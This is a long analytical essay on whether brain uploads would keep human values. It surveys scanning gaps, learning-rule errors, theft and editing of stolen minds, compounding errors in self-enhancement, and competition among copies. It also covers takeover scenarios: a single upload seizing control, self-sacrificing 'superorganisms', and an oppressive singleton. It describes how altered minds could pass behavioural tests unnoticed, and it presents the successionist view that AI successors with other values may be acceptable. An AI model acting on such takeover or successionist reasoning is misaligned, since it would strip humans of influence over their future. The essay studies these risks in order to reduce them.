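For the plan to work, the upload has to care about the same things as the original, in roughly the same proportions, and act on those values even when nobody is watching. An upload that spoke warmly and convincingly of its children but was indifferent to what happened to them would not meet this requirement. The upload doesn't have to be the same person as the original in any deep philosophical sense. It could forget most of its schooldays and still shape the future according to the original's values.

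The upload also has to learn and change its mind much as the original would have, since it would work for years under the plan. This requires the right update rules as well as the right connectome. Finally, its values have to survive the speeding up, copying and enhancement that would make it powerful.

Choosing people for their character requires a more accurate emulation, one that preserves their individual traits as well as typical human ones. Suppose a committee picks a woman for her exceptional honesty, and the emulation behaves like a typical human being but not much like her. The committee would then have done little better than if it had uploaded someone more or less at random.

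Miller was fairly hopeful about imperfect copies because human brains are robust. You could hit a man on the head, infect his brain with parasites and feed him strange information, and he would probably still think much as he did before. Miller allowed that moving a brain to a computer might introduce changes that evolution never protected us against, and that these could stop it from working. Developers would notice a broken upload and switch it off, so a copy that worked well but had slightly different values would be more dangerous.

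## The case that imperfectly copied minds would lose human values

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a recent essay on the discussion sites EA Forum and LessWrong, gives reasons to expect copies that work well but have lost the original's values. Its author doubts that goodness and ability are so closely linked that builders must end up with either a useless machine or a real person, and thinks they could easily get something in between.

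One researcher told MIT's McGovern Institute that scientists don't agree on how accurate a copy has to be to count as "good enough", and warned that people might give up their health or independence for a digital model that isn't really them.

### What a scan can miss

A wiring diagram leaves out much of what happens in a brain. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, lists glial cells (brain cells that are not neurons), chemical signals that travel outside the synapses, and whatever neurons store by switching genes on and off. He thinks measuring and simulating everything would be hopeless. Builders would have to decide which details matter, and to do that they need to understand how the brain works.

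The effect of a gap in the copy depends a lot on whether it is random. If a scan misses one synapse in a thousand, scattered across the brain, the upload might become a little slower or more forgetful, and ordinary memory tests would probably detect that. Missing a whole type of signal could be worse. A typical dose of LSD weighs about a tenth of a milligram, yet it changes perception and mood for hours because it acts on the same kinds of receptor throughout the brain. An upload that lacked the chemistry of attachment might likewise be excellent at arithmetic but feel nothing for its children. A spouse might notice this within a week, but tests of skill wouldn't reveal it.

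If Byrnes's theory of the brain is right, builders could reproduce human reasoning well before they could reproduce values such as kindness. He thinks the cortex and a few other regions run large, general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of separate circuits for innate drives such as hunger. In his view, human motives and morality grow out of these drives. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand because it is fairly uniform, and that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study it and the other learning regions.

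An adult's values come from learning as well as innate drives. The conviction that a promise matters, for example, presumably depends heavily on learning, and an accurate copy of the cortex would preserve some of that. But without the drives, the upload might remember the conviction and no longer feel motivated by it.

### Right wiring, wrong learning

An upload could have the right wiring but the wrong update rules. On its first day, it would remember its wedding and answer every question about its values correctly, because the answers would come from connections that the scan copied. If it couldn't learn at all, its ability would suffer first, and testers would notice within minutes because it would forget what they had just told it.

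A subtler error could make the copy learn too much from praise, for example, or too little from other people's distress. Its character would change while it kept doing its job, and each change would look like a normal response to events.

Only a long test would expose this. At five times human speed, ten years of an upload's life would take two years to check, and a project with rivals might test for only a weekend. Even after ten years, the testers would struggle to interpret the result, because they wouldn't know how the original would have changed in that time. After the usual scan, there would also be no living original to compare with the upload.

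Some people hope to avoid the problem by emulating only the brain's fast electrical activity and leaving out the slow changes in cells. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that such an emulation might be accurate for a second, or thirty seconds, but not for ten minutes, and that it would form no new concepts or long-term memories. The essay's guess is that it would be about as useful as a present-day language model, so it couldn't do the years of work the uploads-first plan needs.

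### Thirty seconds of human behaviour

Builders who can't measure how some part of the brain works could use machine learning to infer it. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a version of this for large brains. Researchers would study small animals in which they can record the whole nervous system's activity, learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour, and then apply what they learned to mammals.

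*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mainly argues that the reason to trust an upload is that it is a human mind, and that each gap filled in this way weakens that reason. The essay describes a hypothetical patched-together emulation that behaves just like a person for about thirty seconds and then slowly diverges. Its builders have trained its learning components to learn as well as human neurons, but not in the same way. Everything the emulation learns therefore comes from a non-human process, and what it learns makes up more and more of its mind over time.

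In this case, the emulation might not lose any ability. Builders can easily test whether an artificial part helps the emulation do a task, but it is much harder to test whether the part keeps the emulation kind. Training it to imitate a person helps only up to a point. The essay's example is language models, which imitate people fairly well but don't work like people internally or apply what they have learned to new situations as people would.

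This is also the failure that testers are least likely to notice, because the builders keep adjusting the artificial parts until the visible behaviour looks right. Passing a test of that behaviour therefore proves little about anything else.

How much of this applies to a real project depends on what the artificial parts do. A part that estimates the strength of a synapse from its size could do little to introduce foreign aims, but a part that determines how the mind changes with experience could do a lot. According to the essay, Zanichelli and colleagues mainly address electrical behaviour and offer no convincing plan for the changes in genes and cell shape that occur over hours or days. Those changes matter most for the thirty-second case, which is still a thought experiment.

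### A good copy in a strange situation

Even a perfect copy could change because its life would be so unlike the original's. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience a one-minute wait for a friend's reply as almost 17 hours. It could slow itself down to talk, but would then fall behind with its work. *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?*, an entry on a question-and-answer site, warns that nobody knows how a brain would react to such a strange experience.

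The upload would also have a new body or none. An adult brain has spent decades learning to control one body, and Byrnes worries that it might be badly suited to anything else. He adds that people adapt to paralysis and the removal of glands, so this may not be a huge obstacle.

Severe loneliness would probably harm both an upload's abilities and its values. The upload could complain, and people know what loneliness looks like, so attentive staff would notice. Slow estrangement is harder to spot. An upload that spent nearly all its time with other fast uploads might come to see biological humans much as we see trees, as pleasant but too slow to consult. It would still be as clever as ever and could give reasons for its new opinion.

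Such a change would be value drift if it would have horrified the person who agreed to the scan. It wouldn't be a copying error, though, since the original might have changed in the same way under the same conditions.

### Editing and theft

A thief who stole a copy of an uploaded mind could try thousands of edits to its values, restore the stolen version after each failure, and keep whichever edit made the mind hard-working and obedient. The copy would lose its values but keep its abilities, because the thief wants those. The thief would know exactly what had changed, but the rightful owners might never find out about the theft, because their own copy would be untouched.

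The case for or against uploading therefore depends partly on computer security. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that emulation looks comparatively safe if people can enforce their ownership of computing power, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing power is easy to steal. An attacker could run stolen minds on stolen computers, and so might gain a large workforce overnight.

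They argued that the case for open research also depends on security. Open methods and code should make the technology safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make things worse if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They pointed to some arguments for the more hopeful view, and so tentatively recommended open science and free software.

A project could publish its methods, letting outsiders check its code for hidden edits, and still keep every scan of a mind locked away. But open methods would also make it easier for a thief to run and alter a stolen scan, so the value of the recommendation depends on how well the scans are secured.

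### Self-enhancement and accumulated damage

An upload that enhances itself can check whether its ability has improved by trying harder problems, but it has no equally simple way to check its values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that even a true upload could accidentally damage its values while enhancing itself, or become corrupted by its own power, though the paper adds that safeguards could probably make the process go well. The upload would be a poor judge of the result because it would have to judge its new values by those same values, so if it had stopped caring about fairness, it wouldn't see that as a loss.

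Some invented numbers show how small errors could accumulate. Treat a person's values as 50 components, such as loyalty to friends and dislike of cruelty. The upload modifies itself 100 times, and each time every component has a 0.1% chance of damage, independently of the others. That makes 50 × 100 = 5,000 opportunities for damage, and the chance that all 50 components survive is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0067, or about 0.7%.

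The average upload in this example loses only about five of its 50 components, and how bad that is depends on which five. Losing a slight preference for tidiness would hardly matter, but losing something like boredom, which is Yudkowsky's example, could spoil everything else. Without any checking, an upload would have a 90% chance of keeping all 50 only if the risk to each component fell from one in 1,000 to about one in 47,000 per modification.

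Developers could change the result a great deal by storing the original upload, comparing the modified one with it and repairing any damage they found. The table shows the result if they find 90% of the damage and, separately, if errors tend to occur together.

| What happens | Chance that all 50 components survive |
|---|---|
| Independent damage, no checks | 0.7% |
| One check for new damage after each modification | 61% |
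| Repeated checks, each with a fresh 90% chance of finding any old damage | 99% |
| The same repeated checks, but five components never show up in the tests | 60% |
| No checks, and damage always hits all 50 components together | 90% |

The 99% figure depends on the "fresh chance" assumption. A test that misses a slight loss of compassion today will probably miss it tomorrow too, and five permanent blind spots are enough to return the figure to 60%.

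If damage always hits every component at once, each component faces the same risk as before, but the upload usually keeps all its values and occasionally loses all of them. Developers might notice a total loss more easily than a partial one. Errors could also affect many uploads in the same way. If a thousand uploads install the same faulty upgrade, comparing them with one another won't reveal the error, because they will all agree.

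Whoever repairs an upload also has to distinguish damage from changes the upload made for good reasons. An upload that has come to care about animals over the years will differ from its stored original, and restoring its old indifference would undo such a change. The developers could run the stored original, explain the reasons and ask whether it accepts the change. This seems sensible, but an upload that has become much cleverer than its original might be able to persuade the original to accept any change.

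### Could the research do harm before any upload exists?

Even a project that never finished an upload might endanger human values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* attributes the danger to what researchers would produce before they achieved a true upload. It accepts that a true upload would be very helpful, and probably worth the risk given how dangerous its author expects AI to be.

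To emulate a brain, researchers have to get many things right, some much harder than others. Progress will therefore be piecemeal, and partial emulations will exist long before anyone has a whole upload. The essay uses "partial emulation" broadly, for anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, including a very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron. AI developers could take such pieces and train them into something more capable and less human. On this view, solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem makes the world more dangerous, and a project is far more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

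Eth (2017) compares uploading with two other routes to advanced AI and notes that Bostrom thought the most dangerous of the three was AI that borrows key features of the brain's design without copying any particular person.

A single secret project might withhold its partial results until the upload was ready, but the essay considers a leakproof project of that size implausible. It also rejects the idea of copying a brain without understanding it, because builders would need partial models to test their methods. It names Flourish as a company that would be eager to use such partial results. According to the essay, Flourish has half a billion dollars in funding, and one of its neuroscientists wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

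Some readers objected that a careful project would begin with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence, however long it ran. The author replied that somebody else could take the mouse's cortex, make it vastly larger and train it. Others doubted that leaks would matter, since AI companies are making rapid progress without help from neuroscience. The author answered that the plan to use uploads assumes a human brain can do something important that AI can't yet do. If so, the project will put that ability into a computer before it has a complete person.

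That is a good answer, but it works only if someone can separate the ability from the rest of the mind. If a person's advantage comes from how all the parts work together, 60% of an upload might be worth very little to an AI company. The essay admits that AI seems to have borrowed little from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to neuroscience not having got very far. It also disclaims expertise in the subject and describes most of these opinions as recently formed.

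The argument is a particular problem for people who want to stop AI and use the time to develop uploads. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds that early spending on emulation would pay off mostly under a global moratorium on AI, because the technology needs time to mature. But leaks would also do the most damage under a moratorium. In the discussion of the net-harm essay, its author described emulation research as a kind of covert AI research that would undermine such a pause.

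### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain

Byrnes partly agrees. He expects that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build a brain-like AI, and that somebody probably would. But he thinks connectomics, the mapping of neural connections, would do more good than harm.

His reasoning starts from his division of the brain. A map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, and gives only indirect information about how it learned. Researchers have already published a vast number of papers on the structure of the cortex, so he expects better maps to add little for people building AI. The hypothalamus and brainstem are different because they contain many peculiar circuits that each need separate study, which most researchers have no reason to do. A commenter defending this view under the net-harm essay estimated that scientists carefully characterise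 about ten of the few thousand groups of neurons in these regions each year, a rate at which the work would take centuries.

If people someday have to design the drives of a powerful AI, knowing how compassion works in humans would help them. This use of brain research doesn't require uploading anyone. Byrnes wants scientists to understand human drives first and the learning algorithms much later, and he complains that they are working in the opposite order.

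Byrnes also thinks connectomics makes uploading slightly more realistic. He estimates that if complete maps of human brains already existed when the rest of the science was worked out, uploads might arrive before other brain-like AI by "a year or two, given enough effort and luck". He gives several reasons why they might not, including that builders could use artificial parts for whatever they still didn't understand, which would be good enough for an AI but not for an upload.

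The net-harm essay allows that connectomics may be an exception, but says that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations easier to build. The remaining disagreement is mostly about priorities. The essay favors delaying advanced AI for as long as possible, while Byrnes would accept a small risk of speeding it up in return for knowledge that might make it safe.

Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument here, provided his theory of the brain is roughly right. A connectome can't run on its own, and it is most informative about the part of the brain that interests AI developers least. But the theory is his own, and he presents the post as opinion. If detailed maps of the cortex revealed how it learns, much of his case for publishing them would fail.

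### One selfish person, perfectly copied

Better copying would prevent many of these failures, but not Bostrom's scenario of a transcending upload, in which uploading works before anyone has built a human-level AI. One upload runs itself faster, adds computing power and streamlines its own design, which starts an intelligence explosion. If this happens suddenly, a single mind becomes superhuman while everyone else stays roughly as they were. It could then invent technologies that nobody else has and prevent others from uploading. The future might reflect one egoist's preferences, which Bostrom thought would be "worse than worthless" in the worst case.

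A perfect scan of a selfish person would preserve the selfishness, so comparing the upload with the stored original would reveal no error to repair. The outcome would depend on who is uploaded first and whether anyone else can keep up.

Even an unselfish, conscientious upload with firm views about religion or family life could impose them on billions of people who disagree, sincerely believing it was for their good. The upload's values would all be human, but most of what other people care about might no longer influence the future.

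Eckersley and Sandberg thought in 2014 that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual and give others longer to respond to an upload that was pulling ahead. Faster chips have presumably reduced that advantage since then.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggested, with less confidence, scanning many people's brains before scientists fully understand them, so that more emulations could be made as soon as the science is complete. The first upload would then have thousands of rivals from the start, each with a reason to work faster than the others.

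## The case that competition among uploads would wear human values away

Having many rival uploads would make it harder for one egoist to take over, but competition among them could cause value drift, even if every copy were exact and every person scanned were decent. The uploads who cared most about work would make the most copies of themselves, so the population's values could change without any individual changing their mind.

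*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes this danger at length. Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution to take us somewhere good because it has done so up to now. He thinks this record is weaker evidence than it looks. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, only the surviving planets would have observers, and they would still look back on an unbroken run of success. Even a dependable trend can also end. Bostrom wants to show that we have no good reason to be confident either way, not to predict that this trend will end.

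### Two ways to win by giving something up

In Bostrom's first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, uploads learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload with accounts to do rents an arithmetic module and stops maintaining its own. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to read its goals and run its life. Each step saves money, so doing one's own thinking becomes a more expensive hobby, and uploads who insist on it gradually lose out to competitors who don't.

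Depending on what consciousness requires, the process could end with systems far more intelligent than anything alive today, none of which feel anything. Bostrom said such a society would in a sense be "uninhabited". He objected to it because all its wealth would benefit nobody, not because it would be made of silicon.

The scenario would fail if mental abilities work best in human-sized bundles. A mathematics module might have to develop alongside a particular language module to work with it, in which case whole people would keep their jobs. Economists ask a similar question when they study why firms do some work themselves and buy in the rest, and Bostrom thought their answers would be relevant here. He accepted that bundles might outcompete separate modules but saw no reason to count on it. The human design may be best only for brains that can't copy their parts or send much information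 to one another.

In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the uploads remain whole and conscious but give up most of what makes life worth living. A taste for jokes, dancing, friendship and raising children helped human ancestors reproduce, but it might not help an upload. Bostrom imagined the fittest uploads doing dull, repetitive work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

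### Why incomes would fall

People today can afford hobbies that earn them nothing because for two centuries the world economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom thought this was temporary. It depended on most people not wanting as many children as possible, and on children taking a long time to produce and longer to grow up. The second limit would disappear for uploads, since a copy of a trained adult is already a trained adult. Bostrom thought an upload population might double in days or less.

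Even very fast economic growth might not keep up with copying. If uploads each earn 1,000 times what it costs to run them, and their numbers double every week while the economy doubles every two weeks, income per upload halves every two weeks. After ten halvings, or 20 weeks, they can no longer cover their costs. Expanding into space wouldn't help for long, because even settlers moving outwards at the speed of light would gain resources only as a power of the time elapsed, while unchecked copying would increase the population exponentially. A government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income, while letting people copy themselves freely, would soon go bankrupt.

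This leaves the first obstacle, that most uploads might not want to copy themselves. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) had already explained why a few willing uploads would be enough.

### Hanson's upload economy

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has been uploaded and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would start without her job, her spouse or her possessions. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. When wages are well above that level, the copy can start in debt, having borrowed the money for its own computer. If nobody stops her, she keeps agreeing until contract lawyers' pay falls to the lowest level at which she would still be glad to exist. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, although there are more lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of her.

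The values that spread in this economy are those of capable people who find life worthwhile even when it is hard or short. Lenders would speed this up by looking for people with extreme and adaptable values, who would be the most likely to repay. Hanson expected uploads to lose their taste for "frills" that contribute too little to long-term productivity. They would keep any leisure that raised their productivity enough to justify the time. They also wouldn't become as poor as possible, because a family of copies that multiplied recklessly would go broke. An upload might come to regard the end of a short-lived copy as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Hanson thought the wish for children might be the hardest value to change, though children would usually be a bad investment.

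Hanson developed this idea in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a world run by "ems", his word for brain emulations. Employers train one em to do a job and copy it a million times, and the economy may double every few weeks. These workers are still "recognizably human", which makes Hanson's future much less bleak than Bostrom's. Selection among scanned people can only favour tastes that somebody already has. Even the most driven lawyer presumably has friends and a favourite song, and her copies would keep those attachments.

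In 1994, though, Hanson expected the upload era to end when people learned to alter minds deeply or split off parts of them, and the Mindless Outsourcers scenario begins at that point. The two accounts can therefore describe successive stages of one history, with the worst losses in the second.

Few people would accept all the details of Hanson's book. Fitch's interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* notes that Hanson himself gives odds of less than one in a thousand that the book's forecast is completely accurate. A review in Econlib (2016) accepts uploading for the sake of argument but still says the reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". The claim about wages, however, requires only cheap copying, a few versatile people willing to be copied for low pay, and no effective limit on how many copies they make.

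### How quickly a small handicap adds up

Imagine that 99% of uploads keep some leisure and the other 1% keep none, and that leisure makes the first group grow 1% more slowly in each generation. The ratio between the groups starts at 99 to 1 and shrinks by 1% each time. The groups are equal after *n* generations, where

99 × 0.99ⁿ = 1, so *n* = ln 99 ÷ −ln 0.99 ≈ 457.

With one generation a day, the leisured uploads fall from 99% of the population to half in about 15 months, and to 1% after another 15 months. These times depend heavily on the length of a generation and the size of the handicap.

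| Handicap per generation | Generations until leisured uploads are half | With one generation a day | With one every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 6 weeks | 1,100 years |
| 1% | 457 | 15 months | 11,400 years |
| 0.1% | 4,593 | 12.6 years | 115,000 years |

Screening the first uploads for a love of leisure would only briefly delay its loss. Even if only one upload in a million started without it, a 1% handicap on those who had it would make the two groups equal in number in under four years. To prevent this, the screening would have to exclude every upload without that love of leisure and keep working as the uploads learned and changed.

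The example assumes that copies inherit their original's values exactly, that nobody switches groups, that the handicap stays the same and that no one restricts copying. A "generation" here is better understood as a round of replacement in a full market, in which copies of more profitable uploads replace those that fail to pay for their hardware. It can't be a daily doubling of the population, because 457 doublings would produce far more uploads than there are atoms in the visible universe.

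The most doubtful assumption is that leisure is a handicap. People make mistakes when they never rest, and they miss useful information when they never chat to colleagues. If an hour of play a day made uploads better at their jobs, selection would favour that hour, but it would still count against a second one, however much they enjoyed it. An employer might not even need to give every worker the first hour, since one upload could take a holiday and a million copies of the refreshed upload could then go straight to work.

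### Could play and art survive as display?

Human art and play have lasted, even though much of both might look economically wasteful. One explanation is that they are hard-to-fake signals. A peacock must be healthy to survive with a huge tail, and someone must have a quick mind to improvise a funny speech. Uploads would also want to impress employers and allies, so they might keep writing songs.

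Bostrom gave three reasons for doubt. First, much of the extravagant display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying. Second, uploads might have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. A bank deciding on a loan already relies more on statements and title deeds than on the applicant's watch, and an auditor who could inspect an upload's mind directly would not need to judge it by its songs. Third, many extravagant displays have little value in themselves. At ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth, and future minds might likewise compete by wasting computing power.

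The argument about auditors is the strongest of these, but it is more convincing for some qualities than others. An auditor can check whether an upload is good at arithmetic, but the only way to check whether it can write something that moves people may be to have it write. Art might then survive, but its survival would depend on whether people with money still wanted it.

### Groups of copies that act as one organism

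The pressure would be worse if uploads that cared little about their own survival had an advantage. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that they would. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Such a group could save an upload's state when it was most alert. For each short job, the group would start a new copy from that state and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try a new teaching method on thousands of copies, keep the best pupil and delete the others. Workers who wanted to go on living would resist both practices. In a market where wages only just cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms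 outbid these workers for computers.

Some people may already be willing to let copies of themselves be deleted. Shulman cited a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who regards a copy as a continuation of herself might not much mind the deletion of one version. Others might agree for the same reasons that soldiers risk their lives for a country.

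Deleting copies after a short time also stops their values from changing with experience. A superorganism could therefore be very loyal to whatever its founder cared about, which could be good or terrible. It could also be reckless. Shulman described two powers, each of which could destroy the other but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. For ordinary people that would be a catastrophe, but a superorganism could treat the losses as routine and replace them with new copies.

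Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that successful organisms and organisations share values closely within small units, such as a single brain or a team, but much less on a large scale. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single saved state would therefore give up a lot of innovation. He also thought ordinary property rights and contracts could achieve most of the same gains. For example, an upload could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for itself.

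Hanson's objection seems sound against superorganisms that span a whole civilisation. It is less reassuring about human values, because his alternative also ends the lives of copies that can't pay. He expected his alternative to need less selection than Shulman's devoted loyalty would, but in either economy, people who calmly accepted those deaths would do better than people who didn't.

### What competition might leave behind

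Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* illustrates the general danger with an experiment from 1967. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA, the molecule that carries some viruses' genes, in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself. He moved some copies to a new dish and repeated the process. The strands no longer had to infect anything or build a protective coat, so the ones that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

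Sotala thinks human nature depends on similar constraints. People have separate minds because they can't link their brains, and they keep their desires partly because they can't edit them. As technology removes each constraint, somebody will gain by giving up the traits that constraint had made useful, and Sotala expects the people who do so to dominate eventually.

The comparison with Spiegelman's RNA probably exaggerates how much would be lost. The RNA only had to copy itself, whereas uploads would have to earn the money for their copies by solving problems and dealing with rivals. Intelligence would survive that, and so might curiosity, trust between partners and perhaps consciousness, if a mind can't be that capable without it. Kindness to people who have nothing to offer in return seems much less likely to survive.

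Uploads who love play could also avoid the handicap by working as hard as everyone else now and playing later, once they had secured enough resources. This could work against rivals who also want to spend their wealth on something eventually, and both sides could gain by agreeing to slow down. It works badly against a rival that wants growth for its own sake, because such a rival never stops to enjoy itself and gains nothing from a truce that limits growth. An upload living at subsistence may also never save enough to stop working.

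Uploads who kept their human interests might lose the competition without dying out. Bostrom distinguished extinction from becoming an ever smaller part of the whole, and these uploads' numbers might not fall if the law protected their property. Hanson described people who refused to be copied many times as leaving a "rich but marginalized lineage", and thought they could grow steadily richer from their investments without working.

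Bostrom still counted that outcome as a disaster, because the hard workers would take resources that could have supported better lives. His argument depends on whether those resources would otherwise have gone to such lives. He allowed that unconscious robots might increase total wealth so much that the people who enjoy life would end up with more, even with a smaller share.

### The same pressure without uploads

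People could lose control of their future through competition even if nobody uploaded a brain. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well largely because they need humans. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and listen to them. Governments that can live on oil revenue instead tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less.

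AI that did all this work more cheaply would weaken those reasons. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't, and competing countries would face the same choice. This could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues come closest to Bostrom's worry when they discuss culture. They treat ideas as spreading by being copied. Until now ideas have needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. AI systems that made and passed on ideas could keep such an ideology going however much harm it did. In this account, humans mostly lose their influence over the future. Bostrom worries instead that the inhabitants of the future will come to want different things, which could easily follow from that loss of influence.

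*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by causing a political revolt or wrecking the markets that pay for AI research. An interruption might give people time to change course, though it wouldn't by itself remove the incentive to start again.

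### A single power over copying

Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced. It would tax outsourcing, subsidise minds that still enjoyed life and perhaps forbid the most dangerous kinds of mind. One country couldn't do this alone for long. If protecting leisure slowed its growth by 1%, other countries would eventually overtake it, just as uploads that only worked would outcompete those that kept time for leisure.

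He considered two less drastic options. Uploads could check that each copy was identical to its original, but learning and enhancement would still produce new kinds of mind, and some of the people scanned would be willing to give up leisure from the start. Or they could leave the matter to the market, with everyone who valued human ways of life paying to preserve them. Bostrom doubted this would work because hard workers might steal from those people or lobby for unfair laws, and because those people's descendants might stop caring. The market would also face a free-rider problem. A million people may want such lives to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference and so spends the money on something else.

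The remedy could itself end in the permanent loss of most human values. Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton increases the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. Shulman's work shows how uploads would make such a regime easier to run. A ruler could copy one loyal police officer until there was an officer for every resident, and replace each one with a fresh copy before it had time to develop doubts. Unlike past dictators, this ruler wouldn't depend on people who could refuse an order. Shulman noted that the same officers could also enforce a liberal constitution or inspect weapons under a treaty.

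Even a good singleton would leave people dependent on it. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about governments that share out the wealth AI produces. If citizens lose their economic power and live on state payments, the danger moves from the market to the state, which then has power over them. A world authority that decided which minds could afford to exist would have that power over everyone, and no one could escape it by moving elsewhere.

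The authority could adopt a narrower, less frightening rule that leaves people's values alone and limits each upload to one copy a year. With a 1% handicap, the fall from 99% to half would then take over 450 years instead of 15 months, and people could use the time to see whether human interests were disappearing. But Hanson warned that uploads might use cryptography to hide their copying. Enforcing even this rule could mean inspecting every large computer in the world, and the inspectors would need most of the powers that make a singleton dangerous.

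Sotala expects every attempt of this kind to fail. Bostrom was less pessimistic, but he said nobody knows whether competition would destroy what we value. He added that even if only a singleton could prevent it, whether to promote one now is a separate question. A permanent world power is a poor precaution against a danger that uncertain. A temporary limit on copying, agreed before the first uploads had millions of descendants with an interest in opposing it, would be easier to defend and to undo.

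## The case that successors with other values need not be a loss

The dangers described so far are dangers only if it would be bad for successors to stop caring about what humans care about. Some AI researchers and philosophers doubt that it would be. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly argued that digital life is the desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos and that it would be wrong to restrain it. David A. Price recalled this in an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, which is excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Price that few people think this way, but that those few are very influential.

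People often call this view "successionism", a label that covers opinions with little in common. In *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes people who want AIs to take over even at humanity's expense from people who would put aligned AIs in charge because humans would be better off. Alexander finds the second group's view plausible, but it doesn't involve accepting other values, since the AIs would serve ours.

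Those who accept successors with other values give four main reasons: AIs would be our descendants, and descendants always differ from their ancestors; what matters is how good a life is, whoever lives it; nobody knows that a strange mind's aims would be worthless; and succession is coming anyway. Someone can hold any of these views without the others, and hardly anyone who holds them would welcome just any successor.

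### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the comparison between future machines and children famous in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He called these machines "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, 2025), and for that reason he was less alarmed than many people. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in a 1994 essay that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children. He added that it was our job to see that the long work of evolution didn't end in meaningless waste, so he presumably wouldn't have welcomed a paperclip maximiser as a successor.

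The comparison with descendants has some force because we already expect ours to disagree with us. A devout farmer in 1300 would find much of modern life wicked, yet few people today wish he had been able to make his values permanent.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson says that in the general theory of natural selection, your descendants are the things you help to cause that resemble you and tend to cause more things like themselves. Resemblance can pass through culture as well as DNA, so a novel can be its author's descendant if it leads other people to write similar novels. Even pebbles that you kick into other pebbles count, but they aren't worth much to you because they share very few of your features and soon stop rolling.

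Hanson observes that evolved creatures tend to be wary of coexisting rivals, even similar ones, and indulgent towards their descendants, even different ones. He counts future AIs as descendants. In his view, the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely in many circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs will meet these standards well because they are absorbing nearly everything they can from human culture.

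An AI steeped in human culture that left our biological grandchildren in peace would easily meet Hanson's standards. One that killed them would do badly on harm to other descendants, but Hanson doesn't say how much each standard counts, so it might still score well overall if it inherited our engineering and spread across the galaxy. The fact that evolved creatures tend to do something also doesn't mean we should do it, since evolution gave us a taste for revenge too. One commenter told Hanson that people rarely care about descendants simply as descendants, and are attached to particular people and to humanity in general.

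Human children also inherit much more than culture. A daughter who rejects her parents' religion and politics still has a human brain, with much the same capacity for affection, boredom and grief. Her parents can be relaxed about her opinions because they didn't have to build those capacities themselves. A good upload would have the same capacities. An AI trained on human writing might pick up some of them from the text, and a machine built to count grains of sand need not have any.

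In 2018 Paul Christiano questioned the comparison of AIs to children. People who make it imagine AIs spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art. He thought it would be just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some strange equivalent of profit, though he didn't consider either picture accurate.

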